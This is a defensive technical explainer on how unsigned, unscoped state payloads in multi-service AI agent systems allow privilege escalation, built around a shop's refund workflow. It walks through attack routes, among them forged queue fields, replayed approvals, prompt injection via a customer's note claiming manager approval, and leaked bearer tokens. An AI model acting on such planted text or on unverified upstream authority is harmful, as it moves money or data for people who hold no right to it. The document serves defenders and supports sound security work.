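# Trust in agent state that passes between services: how unsigned and unscoped payloads escalate privilege, and how to prevent it

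## Agents split across services, queues and stores

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by repeatedly planning a step, acting through software tools and observing the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into the model, a "harness" that runs the loop and turns the model's output into actions, and a "scaffold" that gives the model access to tools, memory and outside services. All of this can run as one program on a developer's laptop, but in production companies often spread it over several services on different machines, which then have to hand the task to one another. The data that one service gives another so that it can continue the task is the *state payload*. It typically includes the conversation so far, the user the agent is working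 for, what a person has approved, which limits apply and, often, a credential.

A service that receives a payload usually cannot see how it was produced. If the service acts on the payload without checking who wrote it, anyone who can write or alter a payload can make the service use its own authority on their behalf. This is privilege escalation, in which someone gains powers that nobody granted them.

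### Why one program becomes several

The first reason to split an agent across services is that it may need minutes to run, while a web request is a short exchange. *Deploy an AI Agent with Async Workers*, a guide from the hosting company Railway, therefore has one service accept the request and put it in a queue, while a separate worker service takes tasks from the queue and runs the agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same layout with Celery, a task queue for Python, and its sample code retries a failed task up to three times, a minute apart.

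Crashes are another reason to split an agent across services. Anthropic at first ran every part of its hosted agents in a single container, an isolated package of software that starts and stops as a unit. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the session was lost if its container failed, and an engineer investigating a stuck container had to open a shell inside it, though it often held user data. Anthropic then separated the session log, the harness, and the sandbox in which the model's code runs. If the harness crashes, a replacement can now read the log and resume from the last event. Sessions also no longer wait for a container they may never use, which cut the median delay before the first output by roughly 60%.

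The separation also improved security. In the old design, code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the credentials to where code in the sandbox could not access them. Splitting an agent therefore removes some exposures, but it also adds hand-offs, each of which needs its own protection.

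Operators can also scale separate services independently. In LangChain's *Agent Server*, a commercial system for running agents, API servers take requests from clients and queue workers execute the agent. Operators add API servers as requests increase and workers as the backlog grows. Each worker handles up to ten runs at once by default. Workers record a regular "heartbeat", and every two minutes a sweeper process returns to the queue any run whose heartbeat has lapsed, so another worker can take over if a machine fails. The new worker may never have handled the task before, and depends entirely on what the queue and the database contain.

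Human approval is another reason to store an agent's state. Companies have reason to want a person to decide before an agent does something costly. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an enterprise survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported lost revenue from agent failures. Because the reviewer may not be available right away, LangChain saves the agent's state and frees the machine's resources while it waits for the person to approve the transaction. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for Python developers similarly describes how an application can store a paused run "in a database or queue" and rebuild it later, possibly in a different process.

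The resulting layout is similar across systems. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026), for example, describes a research assistant with an API layer, a service layer, three queues on Redis (a fast in-memory data store) and a PostgreSQL database of 13 tables. Customer-facing agents are often split into stages as well. Reid and colleagues report from their talks with industry that a routing agent may send a query to a specialist agent along with the entire original context. They see this as an advantage because little is lost between stages, but it also means that the last stage receives everything the first one took in, whether or not it needs it.

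### A refund, from request to payment

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The shop allows a customer to get back up to $50, and a staff member must approve each refund before any money moves.

A customer logs in and reports that a kettle arrived cracked. The *intake service*, the only part of the system that the customer's browser contacts, checks the login, builds a payload and places it in a *queue*. The queue runs on a broker, a server that holds messages until another program collects them. The browser receives a task number and can check the task's status later.

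An *agent worker* collects the task. It sends the customer's message and the order details to the model, which returns a proposed tool call to refund $42 to the card used for the order. Since the refund needs approval, the worker doesn't carry out the call. Instead, it saves a copy of the agent's state, called a checkpoint, to the *checkpoint store* and goes on to other tasks. An hour later a staff member reads the request on a review page and clicks "approve". The review page sets a field in the payload to true and puts the task back in a queue.

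The approved payload goes last to the *payout worker*, the tool service in this workflow. The worker instructs the shop's payment provider to send the money, using a payment key that only it holds. The shop also pays its suppliers through this worker, so the key allows payments of up to $5,000 to any payee.

This is the payload as it reaches the payout worker:

```json
{
  "user": "cust_4821",
  "role": "customer",
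  "approved": true,
  "limit": 50,
  "amount": 42,
  "payee": "card_7730",
  "notes": "Kettle arrived cracked. Please refund.",
  "credential": "tok_9f2c"
}
```

The first two fields identify the customer and the kind of account. `approved` records the reviewer's decision, and `limit` is the shop's ceiling in dollars. `amount` and `payee` describe the payment, and `notes` holds the customer's own words. `credential` is a token that the shop's internal order and refund services accept. The intake service attached it so that later services could look up the order. The payment key is separate and never enters the payload.

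The example is realistic: Wu and colleagues worked with an invoice agent that follows nearly the same sequence of verifying the invoice, obtaining approval, paying, checking the receipt and recording the transaction. Real systems also pass approvals as data. In Agno's *Durable Continue*, sample code for an agent framework, a person's confirmation goes into the payload of the paused queue entry, and whichever worker claims that entry continues the run. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for JavaScript developers describes a saved run state that contains application data and approvals, including any decision to approve a given tool for the rest of the run. Developers can keep this state in a database or send it with a request. OpenAI advises them to leave secrets out of the application data unless they intend the secrets to travel with the state.

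Systems store the payload in different places. In the Celery example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the task's input and the agent's configuration are arguments of the queued task, and the worker builds the agent from whatever configuration arrives. LangChain uses Redis only for signals between servers and workers, and keeps the data of each run in PostgreSQL. Write access to the broker therefore matters more in the first design, and write access to the database matters more in the second. Neither location gives the receiving worker a way to tell a genuine approval from a false one.

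### Boundaries and proofs

MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a *trust boundary* as a line drawn through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. Validation allows data to cross. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists service APIs, separate processes and containers as examples, and notes that calls across these boundaries often need authentication and authorization. By that standard, the kettle refund crosses a trust boundary at almost every step.

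It is easy to guard only the first agent in a chain. OpenAI's agent toolkit can check incoming requests automatically, but OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says these input checks run only for that first agent. MITRE's catalogue lists mixing trusted and untrusted data in one structured message as a separate weakness. The refund payload has this weakness because it places a sentence typed by a customer three lines below the ceiling set by the shop.

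*Authentication* establishes who is making a request. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as proving control of something bound to an account, such as a password or a key. *Authorization* is the decision about what that party may access or do. The intake service authenticates the customer when it checks the login, while the $50 rule concerns authorization. The payout worker described so far performs neither step itself and relies on the results of both in the payload.

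*Integrity* means that data have not changed since their author wrote them. Programs commonly prove it with a message authentication code or a digital signature. A *message authentication code*, or MAC, is a tag computed from the message with a secret key that sender and receiver share. If anyone without the key alters the message, the tag no longer matches. Because both sides hold the key, a MAC cannot prove which of them produced the tag. A *digital signature* is made with a private key and checked with a public one, so the payout worker could verify an approval without being able to forge it. NIST points out that a signature neither hides the data nor prevents replay, in which an old but valid message is presented again.

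A *bearer credential* works for whoever has it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, specifies that the holder of a bearer token can use it without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The token in the refund payload is a bearer token, so anyone who can read the queue or the checkpoint store can copy and use it.

### What the model reads and what the code acts on

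OpenAI's *Context management* guide distinguishes two kinds of "context" in agent programming. The first is a local object that the program's code and tools can read and change, and that never goes to the model. The second is the conversation history, which is all the model receives. In the refund workflow, the agent worker sends `notes` to the model, while `approved`, `limit` and `payee` are for the payout worker's code.

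In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in text the model reads so that the model follows them. For example, a customer might write in the notes that a manager has already agreed to $500. The model may ignore this or act on it, and the outcome can vary with the wording. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that developers prevent SQL injection by having the database keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model enforces no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

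Fields read by code fail more predictably. If the payout worker pays whenever `approved` is true and `amount` does not exceed `limit`, an attacker who can change those fields controls the result every time, without having to persuade a model. That reliability makes the attack worse in one respect, but cryptography can address it. The worker can check a signature over `approved` and reject the payload if the check fails. A signature over `notes` would achieve much less, because it could confirm only that the customer's text arrived unaltered, and that text could still be an attack.

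However, data can cross this division in both directions. The model proposes the amount and the payee, so content from the notes can end up in fields that the code acts on. OpenAI also lets developers generate the model's standing instructions from the local object, for example to insert the user's name, which turns a field intended for code into text for the model.

### "Unsigned" and "unscoped" in the refund payload

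The payload above is *unsigned*, meaning it carries no cryptographic proof of who wrote it or that it is unchanged. The line `"approved": true` looks the same whether the review page, a bug, or someone with write access to the queue set it.

The payload is also *unscoped*, meaning that it carries or implies more authority than the task needs, or authority with no limit on user, action, time or recipient. The task needs one payment of $42 to one card. The token in the payload is not tied to this customer or order, has no expiry date, and works at several of the shop's services. A more serious problem is that the payload triggers the use of a payment key it doesn't contain, which can send up to $5,000 to anyone. The $50 limit is only a number in the payload, and the payment provider has no record of it.

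Fixing only one defect would leave the shop exposed to the other. If the shop signed the payload without changing its contents, nobody could alter the limit undetected, but a copied token would still work, and a mistake by the service that signs the limit could still send out $5,000. If the shop gave the payout worker a key capped at $50 but left the payload unsigned, an attacker with access to the queue could repeatedly forge $50 refunds to their own card.

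## How a field in a payload becomes a privilege

The payout worker decides whether to pay from three fields of the payload: `approved`, `amount` and `limit`. An attacker can exploit this by forging a field, resending an old payload, or planting text that leads an uncompromised service to write something false. An attacker can also use the token in the payload, which works for much more than this refund. Each attack requires different access and costs the shop a different amount.

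### Forging or editing a field

The attacker needs write access to the queue that feeds the payout worker, or to the checkpoint store the workflow resumes from, to forge a field. A contractor with a database password has that access, as does anyone who has taken over another internal program that uses the same broker. The attacker copies the format of the kettle refund, sets `approved` to true, raises `limit` and `amount` to 5,000, and enters their own card as `payee`.

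The payout worker now treats the payment as approved by a staff member and the limit as set by the shop, though neither is true. The amount passes the limit check because the attacker wrote both numbers. The payment provider receives a valid key and a sum within the key's ceiling, so it pays. The shop loses $5,000 per message, and because nothing in the workflow counts payments, ten messages would cost it $50,000.

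*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents built with an open-source framework, describes the same weakness in messages between agents. If an attacker changes the sender's identity or role label, the receiving agent may misjudge how much authority the message carries. According to the survey, the damage can also spread, because agents summarize false messages, store them in memory and pass them on. For example, if an attacker changed `role` to "staff" in a saved checkpoint, the false role would return whenever the run resumed, even if the attacker had since lost access.

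### Replaying a valid payload

In a replay, every field is genuine. The attacker needs a copy of an approved payload and a way to put it back in the queue. The payout worker treats the old approval as permission for a new payment, because nothing in the payload records that the shop has already paid. Each replay sends another $42 to the customer's card, so the attacker has to be the customer or someone working with them.

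This can also happen without an attacker. If a payment goes through but the provider's confirmation times out, the worker may record a failure and try again. The Celery sample in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* allows up to three retries. With that setting, the customer could receive four payments instead of one, which is $126 too much.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use "authorization decay" for the wider problem of once-valid authority becoming stale or excessive as a workflow continues. Expiry dates help only partly, because a token can outlive its task. The survey therefore recommends also tracking when a person gave approval, how far the workflow has progressed, how often the action has run, and whether anyone has revoked the permission. It warns against simply asking people to approve more often, since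 tired reviewers tend to grant broad, lasting approvals.

### Misleading an honest service

An attacker needs only a customer account to plant text. Suppose the customer falsely claims that a manager agreed to a $500 refund and asks for the refund limit to be raised to match. If the model follows this text and the agent worker lets the model's output fill in any field of the payload, the worker writes 500 into both `limit` and `amount` and submits the refund for approval.

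The staff member sees a refund within its limit, perhaps with a summary that mentions the manager, and approves it. The payout worker accepts the limit, which a genuine service wrote. The shop pays $458 more than it owed, and the customer could have asked for $5,000.

Human review is a weak defense if the reviewer relies on what the agent reports. In an example from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a planted entry in an assistant's memory leads it to report that a fraudulent supplier payment is safe, and a finance employee approves the payment. Sotiropoulos co-leads OWASP's work on agents. OWASP is a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks.

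The loss depends heavily on which fields the model can change. If the agent worker's code copies `limit` from the shop's settings and ignores any value the model proposes, the same text can raise the refund by at most $8, from $42 to $50. A customer whose kettle never cracked could still gain the full $50. Fixing the limit this way makes the shop's loss much smaller, even though the model is just as easy to mislead.

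### Using a credential beyond its task

Because nothing ties the payload's token to one customer, anyone who copies it from the queue, the checkpoint store or a log can look up other people's orders and open refund requests on them. Requests for $50 on each of 200 orders would total $10,000, and the shop would lose whatever its reviewers approved. The money would go to the original cards unless the attacker could also change the payee. The lookups would also expose customers' order histories.

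An attacker may be able to misuse a token without seeing it. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token, which leaks during a hand-off to an agent that should have fewer privileges. An attacker then sends that agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private project or make it public. Text in the refund notes could likewise lead the agent worker to look up another customer's order.

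### The confused deputy

These attacks all rely on a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it, except when a thief uses the copied token directly. Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), based on an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, so the company gave it permission to write files in its own directory, SYSX, where the statistics file was kept. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One user named BILL as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

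Hardy argues that no obvious check inside the compiler would have solved this. Banning output to other directories would have removed a useful feature. The programmers could not have excluded SYSX by name, because the name did not exist when they wrote the code. Some users might also have had good reason to write there. Banning BILL alone would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and "no way to keep them apart".

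Tymshare next added a system call that let a program choose which authority to use for each request. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system also controlled access to things other than files. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that both identify a resource and grant access to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to BILL could not supply a capability for it.

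In the refund payload, `payee` resembles the file name that the user gave the compiler. It identifies where the money should go but doesn't show that anyone has the right to send it there. The payment key supplies that authority. Simple checks run into Hardy's difficulty too. The shop also pays its suppliers through the payout worker, so the worker can't refuse every unfamiliar payee or every $5,000 payment. A capability for the refund might be a reference, created when the customer bought the kettle, that permits only a refund of that purchase.

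The same confusion can recur at every hop. In the $500 refund, the agent worker is allowed to write payloads, and it writes a customer's claim into one as a limit. The review page, which can record staff decisions, attaches a real approval to that false limit. The payout worker then uses the payment key, and the payment provider moves the money because the key belongs to the shop. Each service may correctly identify the one before it, but none checks whether the customer was entitled to $500. Surapani and colleagues describe such an action as "authenticated but semantically detached from the original authorization".

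In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. Surapani and colleagues point out that, unlike with Hardy's compiler, a model's decisions depend on its prompt and can vary, the authority is spread over several people and services, and the harmful request arrives inside ordinary content. The email's sender needed no access to the system, while Hardy's user had to type a file name into a command.

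### How far one bad payload reaches

Each service downstream of the attacker can take a certain set of actions with its own keys and permissions. Call these sets A₁ to Aₙ. If every service acts on the payload without checking it, the attacker can choose any action from any of the sets, so the reach of the payload is their union. Now let U be everything the user may do and T everything the task calls for. If every service enforces both, an action must also belong to U and to T:

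```text
Services trust the payload:  A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ ... ∪ Aₙ
Services enforce scope:      U ∩ T ∩ (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ ... ∪ Aₙ)
```

*AI Identity* (2026) reaches the same result for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Whoever compromises a server that offers many tools gains "the union of every tool's permissions". The survey by Surapani and colleagues gives a reason for requiring the intersection of the user's and the company's permissions: a user may ask for something that company policy forbids, and a company may run tools that a particular user has no right to use.

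For the refund, the union covers reading any customer's order, opening refund requests on any order, and paying up to $5,000 to anyone, as often as messages arrive. That is the reach of a payload inserted before the agent worker. One inserted in the last queue reaches only the payout worker, but the payout worker holds the most valuable key. The scoped reach is far smaller:

| Source of the limit | Largest payment | Permitted payee | How often |
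|---|---:|---|---|
| What the customer may receive | $50 | Card used for the order | Once per order |
| What the approved task calls for | $42 | `card_7730` | Once |
| What the payout worker can do | $5,000 | Anyone | No limit |
| What all three allow | $42 | `card_7730` | Once |

A single bad message can therefore move about 119 times as much money in the trusting design as in the scoped one. Even with scoping, a dishonest customer could receive $42 for an undamaged kettle.

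A limit on each action also doesn't restrict the combined effect of many permitted actions. A customer with 20 orders could make 20 false claims, each within the rules. Surapani and colleagues count such combined effects among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) leaves to future work cases where separately authorized actions combine across agents to cause harm.

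### Implicit and unscoped delegation

Every hand-off in the workflow delegates some authority, often without anyone deciding how much. Surapani and colleagues call delegation *explicit* if it produces something concrete, such as a token or a recorded policy decision, and *implicit* if the receiver infers its authority from an instruction or from the session. *Scoped* delegation restricts the resources, operations, arguments, time and purpose, and any further delegation. *Unscoped* delegation gives the receiver general authority that it can reuse for other tasks.

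Delegation to the payout worker is currently implicit and unscoped, because the worker uses a $5,000 key whenever a suitable message arrives. The token makes the delegation explicit, because the services can check that it is genuine, but leaves it unscoped. The shop could instead scope the delegation but keep it implicit by having the payout worker's code cap each refund at $50 and pay only the card on the order. A forger could still trigger refunds, but could not direct them to a new card.

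Surapani and colleagues recommend explicit, scoped delegation. For the kettle refund, that would be a verifiable permission to refund $42 to `card_7730` once, within the next hour, through the payout worker. A refund is easy to scope because its limits are an order, an amount and a card. An instruction such as "triage these tickets" is harder because the user states a goal and the model decides which operations are needed. Common permission labels don't help much, since a label such as `files.read` doesn't specify which documents are relevant or who may receive them. The survey, which draws on 89 sources, describes the agreement on narrowing authority at each hop as a design intuition shared by a few early proposals. There is still no settled way to state the scope of an open-ended task precisely.

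### How OWASP classifies these failures

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025, after work with more than 100 industry experts. Two of its categories apply directly to state payloads. Sotiropoulos gives one-sentence definitions of both, from the list's release candidate:

- *Identity and privilege abuse* (ASI03) occurs where weak scoping and dynamic delegation "allow privilege escalation and cross-agent impersonation". The causes include cached credentials, inherited roles and permissions that someone delegated by accident.
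- *Insecure inter-agent communication* (ASI07) is a lack of encryption, authentication or "semantic validation" in exchanges between agents. It "enables message tampering, replay, or goal manipulation".

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of agent failures, turns the categories into rules for sorting incidents and allows several codes per incident. ASI03 covers abuse of delegation, credentials or inherited privileges, and ASI07 covers injecting, spoofing, replaying, intercepting or altering messages in transit between agents. By these rules, misuse of the refund token belongs under ASI03, while forged and replayed queue messages come closest to ASI07. The planted notes fall under agent goal hijack (ASI01).

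The fit is imperfect. The payout worker is an ordinary program, so a team that looked only for messages between agents could overlook the hand-off where the money moves. An altered checkpoint fits better under memory and context poisoning (ASI06) because it is not in transit. In Sotiropoulos's account, that category includes cached state and outputs stored for later steps.

The public evidence for the two categories was also thinner when the list appeared. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), names an incident for six of the ten categories, but not for ASI03 or ASI07. For these two, it reports only that leaked credentials let agents act far beyond their intended scope and that spoofed messages misdirected groups of agents.

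### Why an internal network is not enough

If the queue, the database and the workers all run on a private network that outsiders cannot reach, fewer people can write to the queue or copy a token. That may be enough protection for an agent that can only read public documents.

However, network isolation doesn't stop a customer from planting text in the notes, because the intake service is supposed to accept them. It also doesn't stop a retry from paying twice. A network rule can establish which machines may connect to the broker, but not which of them may approve a refund. If a reporting tool can write to the same queue, an attacker who takes over that tool can forge an approval as easily as one who takes over the review page. Isolation makes a break-in less likely, but a successful attacker can still move $5,000 per message.

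Reid and colleagues list the confused deputy among the failures that occur even where one organization controls every agent. They explain that receiving agents tend to assume someone has approved a request from upstream, and that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. They advise never treating upstream output as proof of authorization. They also caution that a system its owner considers internal may include outside agents. If a customer uses an AI browser to file the refund request, an agent that the shop doesn't control has joined the workflow.

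RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* gives similar advice, repeating a software consultancy's principle to assume no implicit trust "even within internal networks". Sotiropoulos likewise describes insecure communication between agents as a problem particularly in internal message systems, where agents exchange plans and results without verifying the sender.

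### Four measures against the four routes

Besides *signing* payloads, the shop can take three kinds of measure. *Binding and expiry* limit an approval or token to one order, amount, payee and recipient, for a short time and, where necessary, a single use. *Scoping* gives each service and credential only the authority the task needs. *Checking the action* means comparing the payment with the shop's own records just before it takes effect, in code the model cannot override.

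OWASP's recommendations draw on all four. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists fixed message formats, digital signatures and nonces (values that a receiver accepts only once) among OWASP's measures for ASI07. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* reports that OWASP also recommends authorizing each action afresh and limiting permissions by task and time.

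The table covers each measure separately. Its entry for scoping applies when the payout worker's refund key is capped at $50 per payment and the token can open only one order.

| Route | Signing | Binding and expiry | Scoping | Checking the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged or edited field | Stops it, unless the attacker controls a service that holds a signing key | Little use without a signature, because the attacker can write a new date and order number | Cuts the loss from $5,000 to $50 per message | Stops it if the check reads the approval from a record the attacker can't change |
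| Replayed payload | Doesn't stop it, because the old signature is still valid | Stops it if the worker accepts each approval once; expiry alone leaves a window | Limits each payment, but not the number of payments | Stops it if the check finds that the shop has already refunded the order |
| Honest service misled by planted text | Doesn't stop it, but identifies the service that wrote the false field | Prevents changes after approval, but not a false field that the reviewer approved | Cuts the possible loss from $5,000 to $50 | Stops a $500 refund, but not a plausible claim about an undamaged kettle |
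| Credential used beyond its task | Doesn't stop it, because the token works without the payload | Limits where and for how long a stolen token works | Restricts the token to one order | Stops it if each service compares the request with the user and task behind it |

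## Queues and event buses

The kettle refund passes through a broker twice, first to the agent worker and then, after approval, to the payout worker. A queue normally gives each message to one worker, while an *event bus* gives a copy to every service that has subscribed to that kind of message, so one forged event can trigger several services at once. In both cases the broker checks which program is connecting and whether it may send or receive, but not whether the contents of the message are true.

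Suppose the shop runs its queues on Amazon Simple Queue Service (SQS), a broker that Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts for its customers.

### Permission to send is permission to spend

The review page needs the `sqs:SendMessage` permission to put the approved refund in the last queue. AWS's *Amazon SQS security best practices* advises customers to keep queues closed to the public, name specific users instead of using wildcards, and decide who gets which permissions on each queue.

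Permission to send to a queue covers any message, whatever it contains. A reporting tool that may send a weekly summary to the payout queue can therefore also send a forged approval, and in effect spend money with the payout worker's key. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) uses the term "unverified task propagation" for tasks that pass between components without proper validation of their origin, scope or intent.

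More programs may be able to send messages to a queue than its own settings show. In SQS, a queue can have an access policy, and so can each user or role. Within one AWS account, an "allow" in either policy is enough unless the other explicitly denies access, according to AWS's support site, re:Post. The shop could name only the review page in the queue's policy and still admit an old role whose own policy allows it to send to every queue. In an example where a partner company may send messages to one queue, AWS also warns that the permission can extend to any user at the partner who holds the AWS credentials.

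### What the worker can learn about the sender

A sender name in the payload does not authenticate the sender, because whoever writes the message also writes that field. If the payout worker accepts only messages containing `"from": "orchestrator"`, the name of the service that assigns tasks, any other sender can include the same value. Requests in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) contain a similar field, `clientInfo`, in which the client gives its own name. The field is useful in logs, but any client can enter any name.

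SQS keeps a better record, noting the user or role whose credentials a program used to send each message. AWS's *attributeNames* shows that a worker can request this record, `SenderId`, along with the message. The same list includes a deduplication ID and a group ID, but the sender supplies those. If the payout worker requests `SenderId` and accepts only messages from the review page's role, it will reject a forged approval from the reporting tool.

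That check cannot distinguish the review page from the reporting tool if they share a role. If a service copies messages from one queue to another, its role becomes the sender of every copy. `SenderId` also doesn't identify the staff member who clicked "approve", or show that an attacker has taken over the review page. And because it isn't part of the payload, a worker that saves only the payload to the checkpoint store loses it.

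If someone copied the refund token from the queue, the shop would find it even harder to identify them, because it could not look up directly who had read the message. AWS re:Post's *How can I find out who consumed my Amazon SQS queue messages?* suggests checking the logs of the shop's own programs, or sending the message IDs to AWS Support to confirm who polled the queue.

### Encryption ends at the broker

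The review page and the payout worker each open an encrypted connection to the broker. Each connection protects the message from eavesdroppers on its part of the network, but the broker has the message in readable form. Through its connection, the worker can verify that the message came from the broker, but not who gave it to the broker or whether anyone changed it there.

Encrypting stored messages helps against a stolen disk, but anyone with permission to receive the messages still gets the plain text, including the token. SecureFlag's *Misconfigured SQS Vulnerability in AWS* explains that SQS encrypts each message when storing it and decrypts it when someone accesses it. By default, SQS keeps an uncollected message for four days, and operators can extend this to 14 days, which is a long time for a token with no expiry date to stay in a queue.

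The NSA makes the same point about MCP, which relies on encrypted connections and does not verify that a message is intact. The agency recommends putting a signature inside the message so that it remains there after the message passes through a broker.

### The refund paid twice

When a worker collects a message, SQS keeps it in the queue but hides it from other workers for a set period, 30 seconds by default, according to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*. The worker acknowledges the message by explicitly deleting it after finishing the work. If the worker doesn't delete it in time, the message reappears and another worker can collect it.

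Suppose the payment provider is having a slow day:

1. At 0 seconds, worker A collects the approved refund and asks the provider to pay $42.
2. At 30 seconds, A is still waiting, and the message reappears in the queue.
3. At 31 seconds, worker B collects it. The approval is genuine and the amount is within the limit, so B also asks for $42.
4. At 45 seconds, the provider confirms A's payment, and A deletes the message.
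5. At 60 seconds, the provider confirms B's payment. The customer now has $84.

The broker could not have prevented this. It can detect only that the message has not been deleted, so it cannot distinguish whether A crashed before paying, crashed after paying, or is still waiting. LangChain's sweeper has the same limitation when it returns a run to the queue after a heartbeat lapses, because the first worker may only have lost its connection.

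The shop could set a longer timeout, but then a failed attempt may take longer to retry. AWS's *Processing messages in a timely manner in Amazon SQS* gives the example of a 10-second job with a 15-minute timeout, where a failed attempt means a long wait before the next one. A longer timeout also doesn't guarantee that a message is delivered only once. SQS keeps copies of each message on several servers, and AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery* warns that if one server is unavailable when the worker deletes the message, its copy may be delivered again later. *At-least-once delivery* means that the broker is designed to avoid losing messages but may deliver one twice. The worker could delete the message before paying the refund, but if it crashed between the two steps, the customer would get no refund.

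Messages that fail repeatedly may go to a *dead-letter queue*, where engineers can inspect them. AWS counts a receive as failed if the worker neither deletes the message nor extends its timeout in time, even if the work succeeded. For example, a bug might make the payout worker crash just after each payment, while it is reading the provider's receipt. If the queue allows two attempts, the customer receives $42 twice before the message moves to the dead-letter queue. When an engineer fixes the bug the next day and moves the failed messages back, the customer receives another $42.

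Moving messages back is therefore a form of replay, so the shop should restrict it. According to AWS, the permissions needed to start such a move include receiving, deleting and sending messages. The dead-letter queue holds the same tokens and customer data as the main queue, so it needs equally strict access rules.

### Making a repeat harmless

An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. Marking an order as refunded is idempotent, but sending $42 is not. AWS tells developers to design applications so that processing a message twice does no harm, so the shop is responsible for preventing duplicate payments.

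SQS FIFO (first in, first out) queues can filter out some duplicates because every message has a deduplication ID. If a second message arrives with the same ID within five minutes, SQS acknowledges it but doesn't deliver it, according to AWS's *Using the message deduplication ID in Amazon SQS* (2025). This helps when the review page loses its connection and sends the same approval again. The sender can choose the ID, or SQS can compute it as a hash of the message body, as described in AWS's *Exactly-once processing in Amazon SQS*.

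Deduplication would not have helped with workers A and B, because the review page sent only one message. Even for FIFO queues, AWS's *Preventing duplicate processing in a multiple-producer/consumer system in Amazon SQS* warns of a constant risk of duplicate delivery when there are several senders and receivers. Deduplication is also weak against an attacker, who can wait six minutes or change one character of the body. If the attacker can predict a deduplication ID, they can send their own message first, and SQS will acknowledge the genuine one and drop it.

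Legitimate messages can also disappear, because the hash covers the message body but not its attributes. If the shop put the order number in an attribute, a customer who reported two identical kettles in quick succession might receive only one refund.

The payout worker therefore needs its own record of what it has paid. The intake service can give each refund request a number, such as `rf_3391`, which later services pass on unchanged. This number is an *idempotency key*. The worker then follows these steps:

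1. Collect the message and read the key.
2. Add the key to a table that accepts each key only once. If the table already shows a finished payment, delete the message and stop.
3. Ask the payment provider to pay, sending the same key.
4. Record the provider's answer in the table.
5. Delete the message from the queue.

If the worker crashes between steps 2 and 4, its replacement finds an unfinished entry and can't tell whether the money moved. It can safely repeat step 3 only if the provider also recognizes the key. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes how a server should do this. The server processes a request with a new key normally, and if the key returns after that request has finished, it sends back the earlier result. It can also store a fingerprint of the request to recognize it later.

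The payments company Ripple applies similar rules in one of its interfaces. If a key arrives while the first request is still running, the server responds with an instruction to try again later. Worker B should have received this response at 31 seconds. If the key arrives with a different request, the server rejects it, so nobody can reuse `rf_3391` to request $5,000. Ripple replays only successful results and removes the entry after a failure, whereas the IETF draft has the server repeat errors too. The key is optional in this interface, and calls without one run independently.

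Each of these protections lasts for a different time:

| Mechanism | What it catches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility timeout | A second worker collecting a message while the first is busy, in most cases | 30 seconds by default |
| FIFO deduplication | The sender submitting the same message again | 5 minutes |
| Provider's idempotency key | A second payment request with the same key | Depends on the provider's policy |
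| Shop's own table | A second payment for the same refund request | As long as the shop keeps the entry |

The shop's entry has to outlast every copy of the message, including one an engineer might restore from the dead-letter queue weeks later, so a temporary record is not enough. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, notes in a reference design for MCP servers that the design's replay records expire with the state they belong to and are "not a permanent business ledger".

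An idempotency key stops a verbatim replay, accidental or malicious, but not a forger who can invent a new refund number for each message, or a customer who files two requests about the same kettle. The worker would need to compare the refund number with the shop's order records to catch either.

### When the model retries

A queue resends a message unchanged, but a language model may reword a request when it retries a tool call that timed out, even if the first call succeeded. A key computed from the request text would then change, and the second payment would be treated as new. Using the refund number as the key avoids this, as long as ordinary code supplies the number and the model can't replace it.

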